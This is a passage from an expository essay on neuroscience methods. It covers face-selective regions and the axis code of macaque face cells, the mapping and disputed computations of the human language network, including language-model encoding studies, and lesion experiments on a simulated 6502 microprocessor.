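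Gauthier's group tested this in 2000 by scanning 11 car experts and 8 bird experts. The right fusiform face area responded more when the experts saw their own category. People who were relatively better at telling birds apart also had relatively larger responses to birds. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, pointed out that this correlation appeared only when people judged where a picture was, not when they had to tell the pictures apart. They suspected that experts were just paying more attention to things they liked. Gauthier's group proposed instead that telling the pictures apart forces novices to make fine distinctions too, which hides the difference between novices and experts.

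Other evidence makes it less likely that expertise explains the whole effect. Even in the studies that found an effect of expertise, the response to faces was at least twice as large. In three other studies, people trained for hours to distinguish unfamiliar objects that did not resemble faces. The training raised activity in a nearby region that responds to the shapes of objects, but not in the face area. A patient known as CK, who had collected toy soldiers, could no longer tell them apart after brain damage, but he still recognised faces normally.

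*Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, a review of the dispute, cites later scans with one-cubic-millimetre voxels that again linked the fusiform face area to expertise. Expertise may well increase the region's activity, but it probably doesn't explain why the region prefers faces.

It is harder to tell whether the region detects faces or identifies them. In favour of detection, the region responds almost twice as strongly to two-tone pictures of upright faces as to the same pictures upside down, in which people struggle to see a face. Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (2000) also found, in *Response Properties of the Human Fusiform Face Area*, that cat and cartoon faces activate the region as strongly as human ones. In favour of identification, Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher (2004) found, in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category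 identification*, that the response was higher when people correctly identified a famous face than when they failed to. They found no comparable relation between activity and performance for types of car or guitar. Kanwisher and Yovel concluded that the region contributes to both tasks.

Average activity is a poor guide to whether a region identifies individual faces, because the region can encode them without its average activity changing from one face to another. The even-sum machines likewise had the same average activity for every pair of digits.

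### What a decoder can read

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues compared patterns of activity across voxels instead of average activity. They split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the pattern for a category such as shoes in one half resembled the pattern for shoes in the other half more than it resembled the patterns for other categories. It usually did, even after they left out the voxels that responded most to shoes. They proposed that the brain represents faces and objects by patterns that spread over a wide area and include weak responses. If so, the fusiform face area might help represent shoes.

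Kanwisher and Yovel doubted this. In one study, the pattern of activity in the face area distinguished faces from other things but did not distinguish bottles from shoes. Some people with brain damage also lose the ability to recognise faces but appear to recognise objects normally.

Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) compared the two views in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, using electrodes surgically placed on the temporal cortex of eight people with epilepsy. Of 357 recording sites, 48 responded selectively to human faces. A classifier that used all the sites could tell human faces from other pictures in every patient. Without the 48 selective sites, it succeeded in only two patients. Within the area the electrodes covered, then, most of the information about whether a picture showed a face came from the selective sites.

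In all such results, a region may hold information that the brain does not use. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein objected that a classifier combines measurements by its own rule, so it may rely on a difference that no other part of the brain uses. A link to behaviour would strengthen the evidence. If people use a pattern to recognise something, they should respond more slowly or make more mistakes when the pattern is ambiguous.

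### From face patches to single cells

Macaques also have face-selective patches. Doris Tsao and colleagues located such patches with fMRI, then used electrodes to record from individual cells inside them. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% responded selectively to faces, which confirmed that the selectivity seen with fMRI was not a product of averaging across cells.

The next problem was to find out how face cells differed from one another. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that cells in the middle patch responded to the geometry of facial features. Usually, a cell's firing rose or fell steadily as a feature moved from one extreme to the other, instead of peaking somewhere in between.

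Le Chang and Tsao then looked for a rule that covered whole faces. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), they used fMRI to find the face patches in two monkeys. They then recorded from 106 cells in the middle patches and 99 in an anterior patch, which earlier work suggested was a later stage of processing.

They also needed a way to describe any face in numbers. They took photographs of 200 faces and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points around the eyes and mouth. The positions of the landmarks gave the face's shape. They then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, and the remaining differences between the pictures gave the face's appearance, such as its shading. Using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, they found the 25 directions of variation in shape and the 25 in appearance that accounted for most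 of the differences. Each face became a list of 50 numbers, or a point in a 50-dimensional "face space", and a computer could turn any point in that space back into a realistic picture.

Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces from this space and showed them all to the monkeys while recording from each cell. For each cell they calculated the average face that had made it fire, counting a face more heavily when it produced more firing. The direction from the overall average face to this one is the cell's preferred axis. Along that axis firing followed a ramp, which suggests a simple formula:

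r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is the list of 50 numbers for the face, c is a list of 50 weights that defines the cell's axis, and c₀ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products. In effect, the cell measures how far along its axis the face lies. For a whole population of cells, Chang and Tsao write this as R = SF + C, where each row of S contains one cell's weights.

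The main alternative to the axis code was an exemplar code, in which each cell responds most to one particular face and less to faces that are less similar to it. An invented example in which faces vary only in width and skin lightness shows the difference. The axis cell's response is 10 + 2 × width + lightness. The exemplar cell responds most to the face with width 3 and lightness 0, and its response is 16 minus twice the distance from that face.

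| Face (width, lightness) | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 16 | 16 |
| (1, 4) | 16 | 7 |
| (6, 0) | 22 | 10 |

The axis cell responds equally to the first two faces, although they look different, and more strongly to the third, which is an exaggerated version of the first. An exemplar cell does neither, so the two codes group inputs differently, like the two machines for testing whether a sum is even.

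### Testing the axis code

Chang and Tsao tested this difference. While still recording from a cell, they worked out its axis and generated 144 new faces for that cell, varying them along the axis and at right angles to it. Firing changed strongly along the axis, but faces that differed only at right angles to it produced nearly identical responses, even when they looked very different.

This result also solved a puzzle about the anterior patch. Some of its cells respond to only a few individuals, which had made them look like detectors of particular people, but those individuals often bear no obvious resemblance to each other. On the axis account, the cell responds to them because they all lie near the same extreme of its axis, which they can do without looking alike.

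The formula also predicted responses to new faces. Chang and Tsao fitted both codes to 1,900 faces, adding a curve to allow for responses that were not perfectly linear, and tested them on another 100. On average, the axis code explained 57% of the variance in firing and the exemplar code explained 42%. Random variation from trial to trial limits any model to about 71%, so the axis code explained around four fifths of the variance that a model could explain.

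Chang and Tsao also ran the same formula backwards to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. They worked out the relation between firing and face features from 1,999 faces, then used it to estimate the 50 numbers for the remaining face. With all 205 cells, they could use the estimate to pick the correct face from a set of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The reconstructed faces closely resembled the originals.

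The reconstructions are weaker evidence about the computation than the engineered faces, although they attracted the most public attention. Reconstruction is a kind of decoding, so the objection of Ritchie and colleagues applies. The monkeys did not have to recognise anyone, and the method combined data from cells recorded at different times. The engineered faces tested a specific prediction about which inputs would produce the same response in a cell.

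The recordings also suggest a division of work between the patches. Most cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, while most in the anterior patch depended more on appearance. Turning the head moves the landmarks, so a stage that relies on appearance could recognise the same person from different angles. This functional decomposition is only partial because the formula doesn't explain how the brain computes the features or how one patch transforms the output of another. The formula starts from 50 numbers that the experimenters calculated using landmarks placed by hand, whereas a monkey's brain has to start from the light on its retina.

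In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that it had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They argued that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent faces through varying firing rates, and that the idea of one cell for each person was a straw man. This is a fair objection to the publicity but a weaker one to the experiments, because in the exemplar code that Chang and Tsao tested, each cell can respond to many faces and each face can activate many cells.

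It is still uncertain which features the axes combine. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022), researchers swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals in realistic pictures of macaques. Cells in two anterior patches responded mainly to single features and hardly at all to particular combinations. This fits a formula that adds up the contributions of features, since a sum has no interactions. But most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once, so they may not be the units into which the brain divides a face.

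### Stimulating the region in patients

Recordings alone can't show that perception depends on these cells. In people, some of the causal evidence comes from patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, whose doctors have implanted electrodes. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, combined fMRI, recording and stimulation in one patient. When current passed through face-selective sites, the faces the patient was looking at appeared distorted. Faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate those sites, and when they stimulated nearby electrodes that were not face-selective.

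Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-selective sites in one patient to test whether the information these regions carry about other objects matters for perception. During stimulation, he briefly saw facial features on whatever he was looking at, such as a box, but the box otherwise looked the same. This suggests that activity in the region contributes to seeing faces in particular, though a single patient's description might miss subtle effects on how he saw objects.

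Schrouff and colleagues electrically stimulated 52 fusiform sites, which distorted perception at some of the face-selective sites but not at others. The effective sites lay towards the back of the gyrus. Face-selective sites can therefore differ in how much perception depends on them, or at least in how easily a current disturbs it.

Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, note that nobody knows whether the stimulating current mainly excites or inhibits neurons, and that it may spread to passing fibres. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) reports that, in one patient, stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced face selectivity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. When a patient sees a distorted face, the cause could therefore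 be changes far from the electrode.

Even a perfectly confined current would not distinguish the rival codes, because disturbing the cells would also distort faces if they used an exemplar code. A better test would activate cells whose axes were already known and check whether the perceived face changed along those axes. This would be a substitution, like swapping a single parity in the even-sum machine.

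### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

The axis code describes how face cells respond to faces, so it doesn't settle whether they use a special rule for them. In 2023 Kasper Vinken and colleagues argued that face cells have no such rule. They showed macaques hundreds of non-face objects while recording from cells in and around the face patches, and a cell's responses to these objects predicted how strongly it would prefer faces. A neural network trained to classify general objects captured this relation, but colour and simple shape did not. On this account, each cell has one axis in a space of all objects, and faces happen to lie towards one end of it.

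Shi, Bi and colleagues tested that prediction in Tsao's laboratory (*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, 2026). They showed monkeys more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture with 60 numbers taken from an object-recognition network. For each cell, they calculated one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. The two should agree if the cell has a single axis.

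Over the response as a whole, the axes calculated from objects and from faces did not agree. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. But when Shi and colleagues divided the response into 20-millisecond windows, they found that the two axes agreed at first. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the face axis changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, it clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the object space. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. These changes did not happen when the monkeys saw other objects.

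The change makes sense if the region first detects a face and then identifies it. Detection is easier if all the cells respond to whatever makes something look like a face, but that shared signal is of little use for telling individuals apart. The reconstructions support this interpretation. With only a few cells, the early responses were better for identifying faces, but with many cells the later responses were better, because by then each cell contributed different information. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other.

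Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly right. Vinken and colleagues compared responses to faces and objects but did not follow the code over time, so they could not have seen the switch. Chang and Tsao decoded faces from a window of 50 to 300 milliseconds, which includes both periods. Their formula still describes the response within a short window, but its weights depend on when the response is measured and whether the animal is looking at a face.

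The weights also depend on experience. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) reports that familiarity with a face rotates the axis late in the response. Axes may not be special to faces. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes cells in V4, an earlier visual area, whose responses increase roughly linearly from their least to their most effective natural images.

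Shi and colleagues also tested whether stronger activation triggers the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces produced stronger average responses than some faces did, but only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered it despite producing weak responses. The same cells can therefore be more active when using the detection code than when using the identification code, so we can't tell from the amount of activity which of the two computations they are performing.

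The cause of the switch is less certain. It happened later in the anterior patch than in the middle one, so feedback from the anterior patch is unlikely to produce it. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections within each patch cause it. In their model network, lateral inhibition, the suppression of cells by their neighbours, reversed the axes. To show that the brain works this way, researchers would have to disrupt that inhibition in a monkey and see whether the switch disappears.

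## The human language network: a well-mapped region with a disputed computation

Macaques have face cells, so neuroscientists could study the code for faces one cell at a time. But macaques and other animals don't have human language, so researchers studying it rely on brain scanners, patients with brain damage, and electrodes that surgeons implant for medical reasons. They have mapped in detail the areas that respond to language, but they still disagree about what those areas compute.

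### Sentences and non-words

By 2010, imaging studies had linked the same parts of the left frontal lobe to grammar, word meaning and speech sounds, and also to music and arithmetic. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, suspected that averaging across people had blurred separate regions together, so they developed a functional localiser for language. Participants read sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "boker desh he the driles ler". Readers have to see and sound out both, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences should mostly leave activity related to finding word meanings and combining them.

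Sentences are also more interesting than non-words, and attention alone might have produced the difference. In a second experiment, participants had to remember what they read, which is harder with non-words. The extra effort should have produced a stronger response to non-words, but similar regions still responded more to sentences. A third experiment used speech as well as print. Across 37 participants, the team identified 13 regions, each present in at least 80% of individuals. Finding them takes 15 to 20 minutes of scanning.

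The experiments had two more conditions, word lists and Jabberwocky. Word lists are scrambled sentences. Jabberwocky, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, keeps the grammar of a sentence but replaces the nouns, verbs and other content words with made-up ones, as in "the flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves".

| Condition | Familiar content words | Sentence structure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
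| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Word lists | Yes | No | Intermediate |
| Jabberwocky | No | Yes | Intermediate |
| Non-word lists | No | No | Lowest |

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, review the work that followed. The network's core is a set of areas on the outer surface of the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Activity in these areas rises and falls together closely enough that researchers can find the network from the correlations alone, without a language task. Researchers no longer count one of the original regions, in the angular gyrus, as part of the network, because it also responds strongly to meaningful pictures and is insensitive to grammatical complexity.

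The language network can be located reliably within each person. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) reports that six versions of the localiser, with different instructions, picked out very similar regions in the same individual. *The Extended Language Network* describes further areas that respond to language but whose contributions are still unknown.

### What engages the network

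Fedorenko and colleagues report little or no response in the language areas when people listen to music, do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or think about what someone else believes. Language produced at least twice as much activity there as any other task they compared. These results don't support the idea that language shares its machinery with other activities that involve nested structure, such as music and mathematics, as many researchers expected. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports that even code, which has a vocabulary and a grammar, depends mostly on areas outside the language network that respond to many kinds of demanding task.

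Brain injuries provide causal evidence about what the language areas do. Extensive damage to these areas causes lasting aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce and understand language, while people with small injuries often recover quickly. If the damage stays mostly within these areas, patients can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people are thinking.

Aphasia can also show that a region's activity is not needed for a task. When healthy people judge the meaning of pictures, their language areas respond somewhat, but *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that people with severe aphasia can make such judgements too. From the activity alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the network interprets events of every kind.

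Murphy (2026), in *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language*, warns against concluding from patients with aphasia that language plays no part in thought. He points out that blind people can still smell and hear, yet vision is still a sense. Some thoughts may depend on sentence structure. In a row of coloured balls, "the third green ball" means the third of the green ones, even if the third ball in the row is also green. Sorting cards or pointing at pictures doesn't test the ability to form such thoughts. Murphy's objection limits what aphasia can show about thought in general, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that people can do arithmetic without a working language network.

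All this evidence concerns which inputs and tasks engage the network. The pattern across the four conditions fits more than one account of how the network handles a sentence. Suppose that half the cells in a voxel respond only to familiar words, each adding 2 units of activity, and the other half respond only to sentence structure, also adding 2 each. The voxel's average response is 2 for sentences, 1 for word lists, 1 for jabberwocky and 0 for non-words. A voxel in which every cell responds to both, adding 1 for words and 1 for structure, gives the same four averages. Neither description explains how the cells find the structure.

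When the localiser came out, Fedorenko told Medical Xpress (2010) that the eventual goal was to understand the computations of each region, "but that's a tall order".

### The search for a syntax region

Linguists distinguish syntax, the rules for arranging words, from semantics, which concerns their meaning. Many models of language in the brain assign the two to different areas. In 2011 Christophe Pallier, Anne-Dominique Devauchelle and Stanislas Dehaene reported influential evidence for this division. Their participants read 12-word sequences made up of coherent chunks, which ranged from single unrelated words through pairs, triplets and longer phrases to a full 12-word sentence. Other participants read jabberwocky versions. If a region builds structure, its activity should rise as the chunks get longer.

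| What the region handles | Effect of longer chunks, real words | Effect of longer chunks, jabberwocky |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Activity rises | Activity rises equally |
| Meaning of phrases only | Activity rises | No change |
| Both | Activity rises steeply | Activity rises less |

Pallier's team found that responses in the left inferior frontal and posterior temporal cortex looked like those in the first row. Responses further forward in the temporal lobe and near the angular gyrus looked like those in the second row.

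Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, repeated the study with a changed design. They tested each person on both real words and jabberwocky, located the language areas in each individual, and used separate data to choose the regions and to measure their responses. Activity again rose with chunk length, and it did so even for jabberwocky in every language region except the one in the angular gyrus. But every language region also responded more to real words than to jabberwocky, so none showed the profile expected of a region that processes only syntax.

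In a further experiment, most of the chunks cut across phrase boundaries, like "over the floodlit", which lacks its noun. Activity still rose with chunk length. The rise therefore doesn't depend on completing a phrase, as Pallier's team had thought it did, and may instead depend on the amount of connected text.

A reviewer of the study worried that the localiser was biased towards places where syntax and meaning overlap, because sentences differ from non-words in both. Shain and colleagues replied that an area devoted to syntax would also respond far more to sentences than to non-words, so the localiser should find it. They also found no syntax-only response in the inferior frontal cortex when they used the regions from the original study. This is a good answer if the proposed syntax area fills several voxels, but it doesn't exclude syntax cells mixed in with other cells, as in the invented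 voxel with two populations.

*Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children* reports signs of such a finer division. In three left-hemisphere regions, the patterns of activity across voxels for one type of task resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for the other type. The amount of activity in a region did not separate grammar from meaning. The tasks could differ in ways besides grammar and meaning, so the separate patterns are only suggestive.

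Other experiments have tried to identify the operation without assigning it to a smaller region. Mollica and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, swapped neighbouring words in sentences. The network kept responding strongly as long as nearby words could still combine into a meaning. Readers might get that meaning by repairing the word order and then working out the sentence's grammatical structure, or just by associating related words that are close together.

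Sentences presented backwards can distinguish the two accounts, because related words stay close together but the grammar is hard to recover. If word association were enough to drive the network, its response should stay high. The response fell, and *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* concludes that the network needs input it can parse to respond fully. This result constrains the computation more than another map of the network would, although it is compatible with many parsing procedures.

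### What electrodes add

In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences* (August 2024), Murphy and Woolnough objected that the review by Fedorenko and colleagues relied too much on fMRI measures of selectivity and treated the network as a single uniform thing. Both have worked with recordings from inside the skull, which track activity to within milliseconds at sites much smaller than a language area.

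Their best evidence against uniformity comes from 36 epilepsy patients who read sentences, word lists and non-word versions of both, one item at a time. In *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading*, Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023) sorted 174 active frontal and temporal sites by how each site's responses to sentences and word lists differed, and found two types.

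At 71 sites, activity rose over the course of a sentence but not over a word list. The other 103 sites mostly responded less to words in sentences than to words in lists, perhaps because the context made the words easier to process. Sites of both types often lay close together in the same patient. At the sites where activity rose, frontal activity came about 150 milliseconds before temporal activity, but at the others it came about 70 milliseconds after.

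fMRI is too slow and too coarse to show most of this division. The recordings show that cells within the network do different things, but they are poor evidence for a syntax region. Both types of site occurred in the frontal and temporal lobes, and the climb was weak or absent for jabberwocky, which has sentence structure. Woolnough and colleagues attribute it mainly to the build-up of meaning.

Murphy and colleagues have more direct evidence that some tissue handles structure separately. It comes from another set of recordings, described in the study of children. Along the lower bank of the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe, some sites responded to whether words were real and nearby sites responded to whether words formed a phrase, but no site responded to both. Fedorenko and colleagues cite intracranial recordings that found the opposite: every population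 that responded to the combining of words also responded to their individual meanings. Surgeons place electrodes where patients need them, so each team samples only part of the network, and both results could be correct for different parts of it.

A separate experiment held the sounds constant. In Italian, "la porta" can be a noun phrase meaning "the door" or a verb phrase meaning "brings her", depending on the words around it. *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases* reports that fast electrical activity differed between noun phrases and verb phrases that sounded identical. This rules out acoustic differences as the cause, but the phrases also differ in meaning, so the cells may not be responding to structure alone.

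Fedorenko's group accepts that cells in the network differ. Tamar Regev, Colton Casto and colleagues found populations sensitive to different amounts of context, from a single word to several, and these too were spread across the language areas. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether any area has a special role. Murphy notes that damage to the posterior temporal cortex impairs grammar in both speaking and understanding, while damage to Broca's area does not consistently impair the understanding of sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that the posterior temporal area may be the hardest to replace, but think it matters for language in general. Earlier studies of aphasia found similar problems in understanding grammar after damage to any part of the network.

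Murphy has proposed his own functional decomposition, in which the posterior temporal cortex generates a sentence's structure, an inferior frontal area holds it in memory, and a third area, in the middle frontal gyrus, stores one phrase while the reader builds another. If he is right, the third area should respond to heavily nested sentences even when people read silently, and the three areas should respond at different times. Intracranial recordings could test these predictions about the operations each area performs.

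Activity during difficult grammar may also come from having to select more among meanings, rather than from syntax itself. *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, a meta-analysis published in June 2026, finds that demanding syntax activates the network people use for this selection. Because meta-analyses pool group averages, however, they cannot show whether syntax and selection engage the same tissue in any one person.

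### Regressing activity on a model's quantities

The experiments so far compare whole conditions. In model-based fMRI, researchers take a model of a mental process, calculate one of its internal quantities for each moment of the task, and check whether brain activity follows that quantity.

The method's best-known early use was in research on learning. In many models, a learner predicts the reward for an action and then adjusts the prediction using the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. In the early 2000s, researchers calculated this error for each trial and found that the fMRI signal in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rose and fell with it. A contrast between winning and losing could not have separated the error from the reward itself, because an expected reward produces no error.

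For language, one such quantity is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given the preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Another quantity is memory load. One way to estimate it is to count the nouns and verbs between a word and the earlier word the reader must link it to. There are none between "dog" and "chased" in "the dog chased the cat", but there are two, "neighbours" and "adopted", in "the dog that the neighbours adopted chased the cat".

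The regression for one region looks like this:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁(x ∗ h)(t) + β₂(z ∗ h)(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the fMRI signal at time t, x is the model's quantity for each word, and z is a variable the researcher wants to control for, such as how rare the word is. The blood responds slowly, so the operation ∗ h spreads each word's effect over the following seconds. The last term, ε, is the part of the signal that the other terms don't explain. If β₁ is reliably above zero, activity rises with the model's quantity after controlling for z.

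Cory Shain and colleagues used this method in 2020 and 2022 on scans of people listening to stories. Activity in the language network rose with surprisal and, even after they controlled for surprisal, with memory cost. Neither quantity had a comparable effect in the multiple-demand network, a set of areas that supports working memory and other effortful thinking across many tasks. These results count against two accounts of comprehension. If people only predicted the next word, memory cost should have had no additional effect. If they built sentences in a general-purpose working memory, the effect should have appeared in the multiple-demand network.

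A good fit to surprisal does not show how the network calculates the probabilities. A system could calculate the probability of "chased" after "the dog" from a table of common word sequences or from a grammar that predicts a verb. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that the language network is sensitive to surprisal calculated from short word sequences, so some of its predictions may need no grammar. To tell the two procedures apart, researchers need sentences that get a different probability from each.

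The choice of control variables also matters. Woolnough and colleagues regressed their recordings on the number of phrases that a parsing model opened and closed at each word. Inferior frontal activity seemed to increase when a phrase closed. But phrases nearly always close on relatively rare content words, and the effect disappeared once the team controlled for word frequency and length.

### Predicting the response to a sentence

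Large language models provide many quantities besides surprisal. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fedorenko calls them a "candidate model organism" for language, roughly what the macaque has been for vision.

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus. To build one, researchers give a sentence to a language model and record the activations in one of its layers, which form a long list of numbers, f. Then they fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, for each voxel or region:

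predicted response = w · f + b

This has the same form as the formula for face cells, except that the features come from a trained network instead of measurements of a face. Researchers test the fitted weights on sentences they left out of the fitting.

In 2024, Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues built an encoding model from a GPT model and people's responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They used it to find new sentences that should drive the language network especially strongly or suppress its response, and the sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. Surprisal and well-formedness were the main influences on the response, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The network responded most to sentences that were somewhat difficult to process, and its areas largely responded most strongly to the same kinds of sentences.

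Choosing stimuli in this way is a demanding test because the model must correctly predict responses to extreme cases that the researchers selected in advance. Chang and Tsao's engineered faces were a similar test, but they also tested two competing codes. Tuckute and colleagues controlled how strongly the network responded but did not test a rival procedure. Any system that responds to surprisal and well-formedness might respond strongly to similar sentences, whatever computation it performs.

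The regression also makes it easy for a model to fit brain responses even if it works differently from the brain. The regression can give a large weight to any useful feature and ignore the rest, so a good fit shows that the model's activations contain information related to the brain's response, but not that the brain obtained that information in the same way. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) mentions that features from vision models can also predict responses to sentences in the language areas. Vision models don't parse sentences, so they presumably succeed because images and language both reflect the structure of the world.

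Comparisons between language models lead to the same conclusion. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity* fitted brain activity with GPT-2, which uses context, and with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Both captured activity across a wide network, although GloVe cannot combine words into a sentence. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that word meaning accounts for most of the match between language models and the language network.

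That finding is compatible with the experiments on backward sentences, even though grammar mattered a great deal in them. If nearly all the sentences in a dataset are grammatical, they differ mainly in their words, so a model can predict most of the differences between responses without handling grammar as people do. To compare how models and brains parse, researchers need stimuli for which different parsing procedures give different results.

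Language models also differ from people in what they learn and predict. For example, they learn to predict where a line of text will break, which is not part of human grammar. As models get larger, they get better at predicting text, but their surprisal values get worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

### How much the network understands

In their 2025 proposal, Casto and colleagues argue that the language network produces only a shallow understanding. In their view, it recognises words, works out how they fit together, and builds an approximate meaning from what it has learned about how people use language. Deeper understanding requires the network to send this meaning to other systems, which construct a model of the situation or relate the meaning to what the person knows.

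The language network doesn't seem to check whether a sentence is plausible. It responds as strongly to "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of grammatical nonsense, as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog. It also responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, so some other system probably links sentences into a story. Equal activity is weak evidence here, as it was in the fusiform face area, because equally strong responses could still have different patterns of activity. Patients who lose language but keep their knowledge of the world are better evidence.

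The clearest case of export from the language network is to the theory-of-mind network, a separate set of areas that responds both when people read about a character's beliefs and when they watch a silent film that requires them to infer what someone thinks. Casto and colleagues find less evidence for export to other areas, such as those that process physical objects or places. They suggest, for example, testing whether the fusiform face area responds when someone reads a detailed description of a face.

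The proposal would also explain why language activates so much of the brain. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a letter to the journal that published Fedorenko's review, rejects the idea of a single segregated language network. Casto and colleagues would expect widespread activity if a specialised network passes its results to systems that also work without language. Both views predict activity in many places, so researchers need to know what each area contributes, and when, to decide between them.

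The idea that the language network exports meaning to other systems is a large-scale functional decomposition, and its steps are still vague. The network might send each result to the system best suited to handle it, or it might send all results to every system and leave each to select the relevant ones. Casto and colleagues say that no single current method can distinguish these possibilities in people, because it would have to both cover most of the brain and measure rapid changes. They also caution that activity in a receiving system would not prove that the reader understood, because someone can try to imagine the scene a sentence describes and fail.

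## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Neuroscientists can check their methods on a machine that people designed, because they can look up how it works. They have no such reference to settle disagreements about the language network.

In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues trying to understand a radio using the methods of their field. They collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged parts go with which faults. If losing one transistor silences the radio, they conclude that it is the crucial part. But cutting the power cable also silences a radio, even though the cable doesn't tune or amplify anything.

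Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about a computer. A researcher in the story finds a spot in the processor that becomes active when certain numbers appear, and concludes that it represents numbers. The spot is actually part of a unit that does arithmetic, and it is active whenever one particular bit in a number's code is on.

These were thought experiments. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real one on a simulated chip.

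### A chip with a known answer

The MOS 6502 and a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the packaging of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor here is a switch that is either on or off. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run the original games.

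Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

Engineers know how the chip works at all of Marr's levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold one byte each. The arithmetic logic unit adds or subtracts the contents of registers, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. This unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this description each method could recover.

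### Transistors that only one game needs

The researchers imitated lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

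If the microprocessor were a brain, a researcher might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game.

The adder shows how this can happen. A one-bit adder handles one column of a binary sum. It receives one bit from each number and a carry bit from the column to its right. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two of them are.

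Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on holds the carry output of the eights column at 0. The chip then calculates 12 + 9 as 5 instead of 21, because the lost carry was worth 16. It still calculates 3 + 4 correctly, because that sum doesn't need the carry. Now suppose that Donkey Kong must calculate 12 + 9 before its first frame to find where a picture begins in memory, and that the other two games never need this carry. Only Donkey Kong fails, even though the transistor has the same job in all three games. A fourth game that needed the carry would fail too. The lesion correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it doesn't show that the transistor's role is to help produce a carry.

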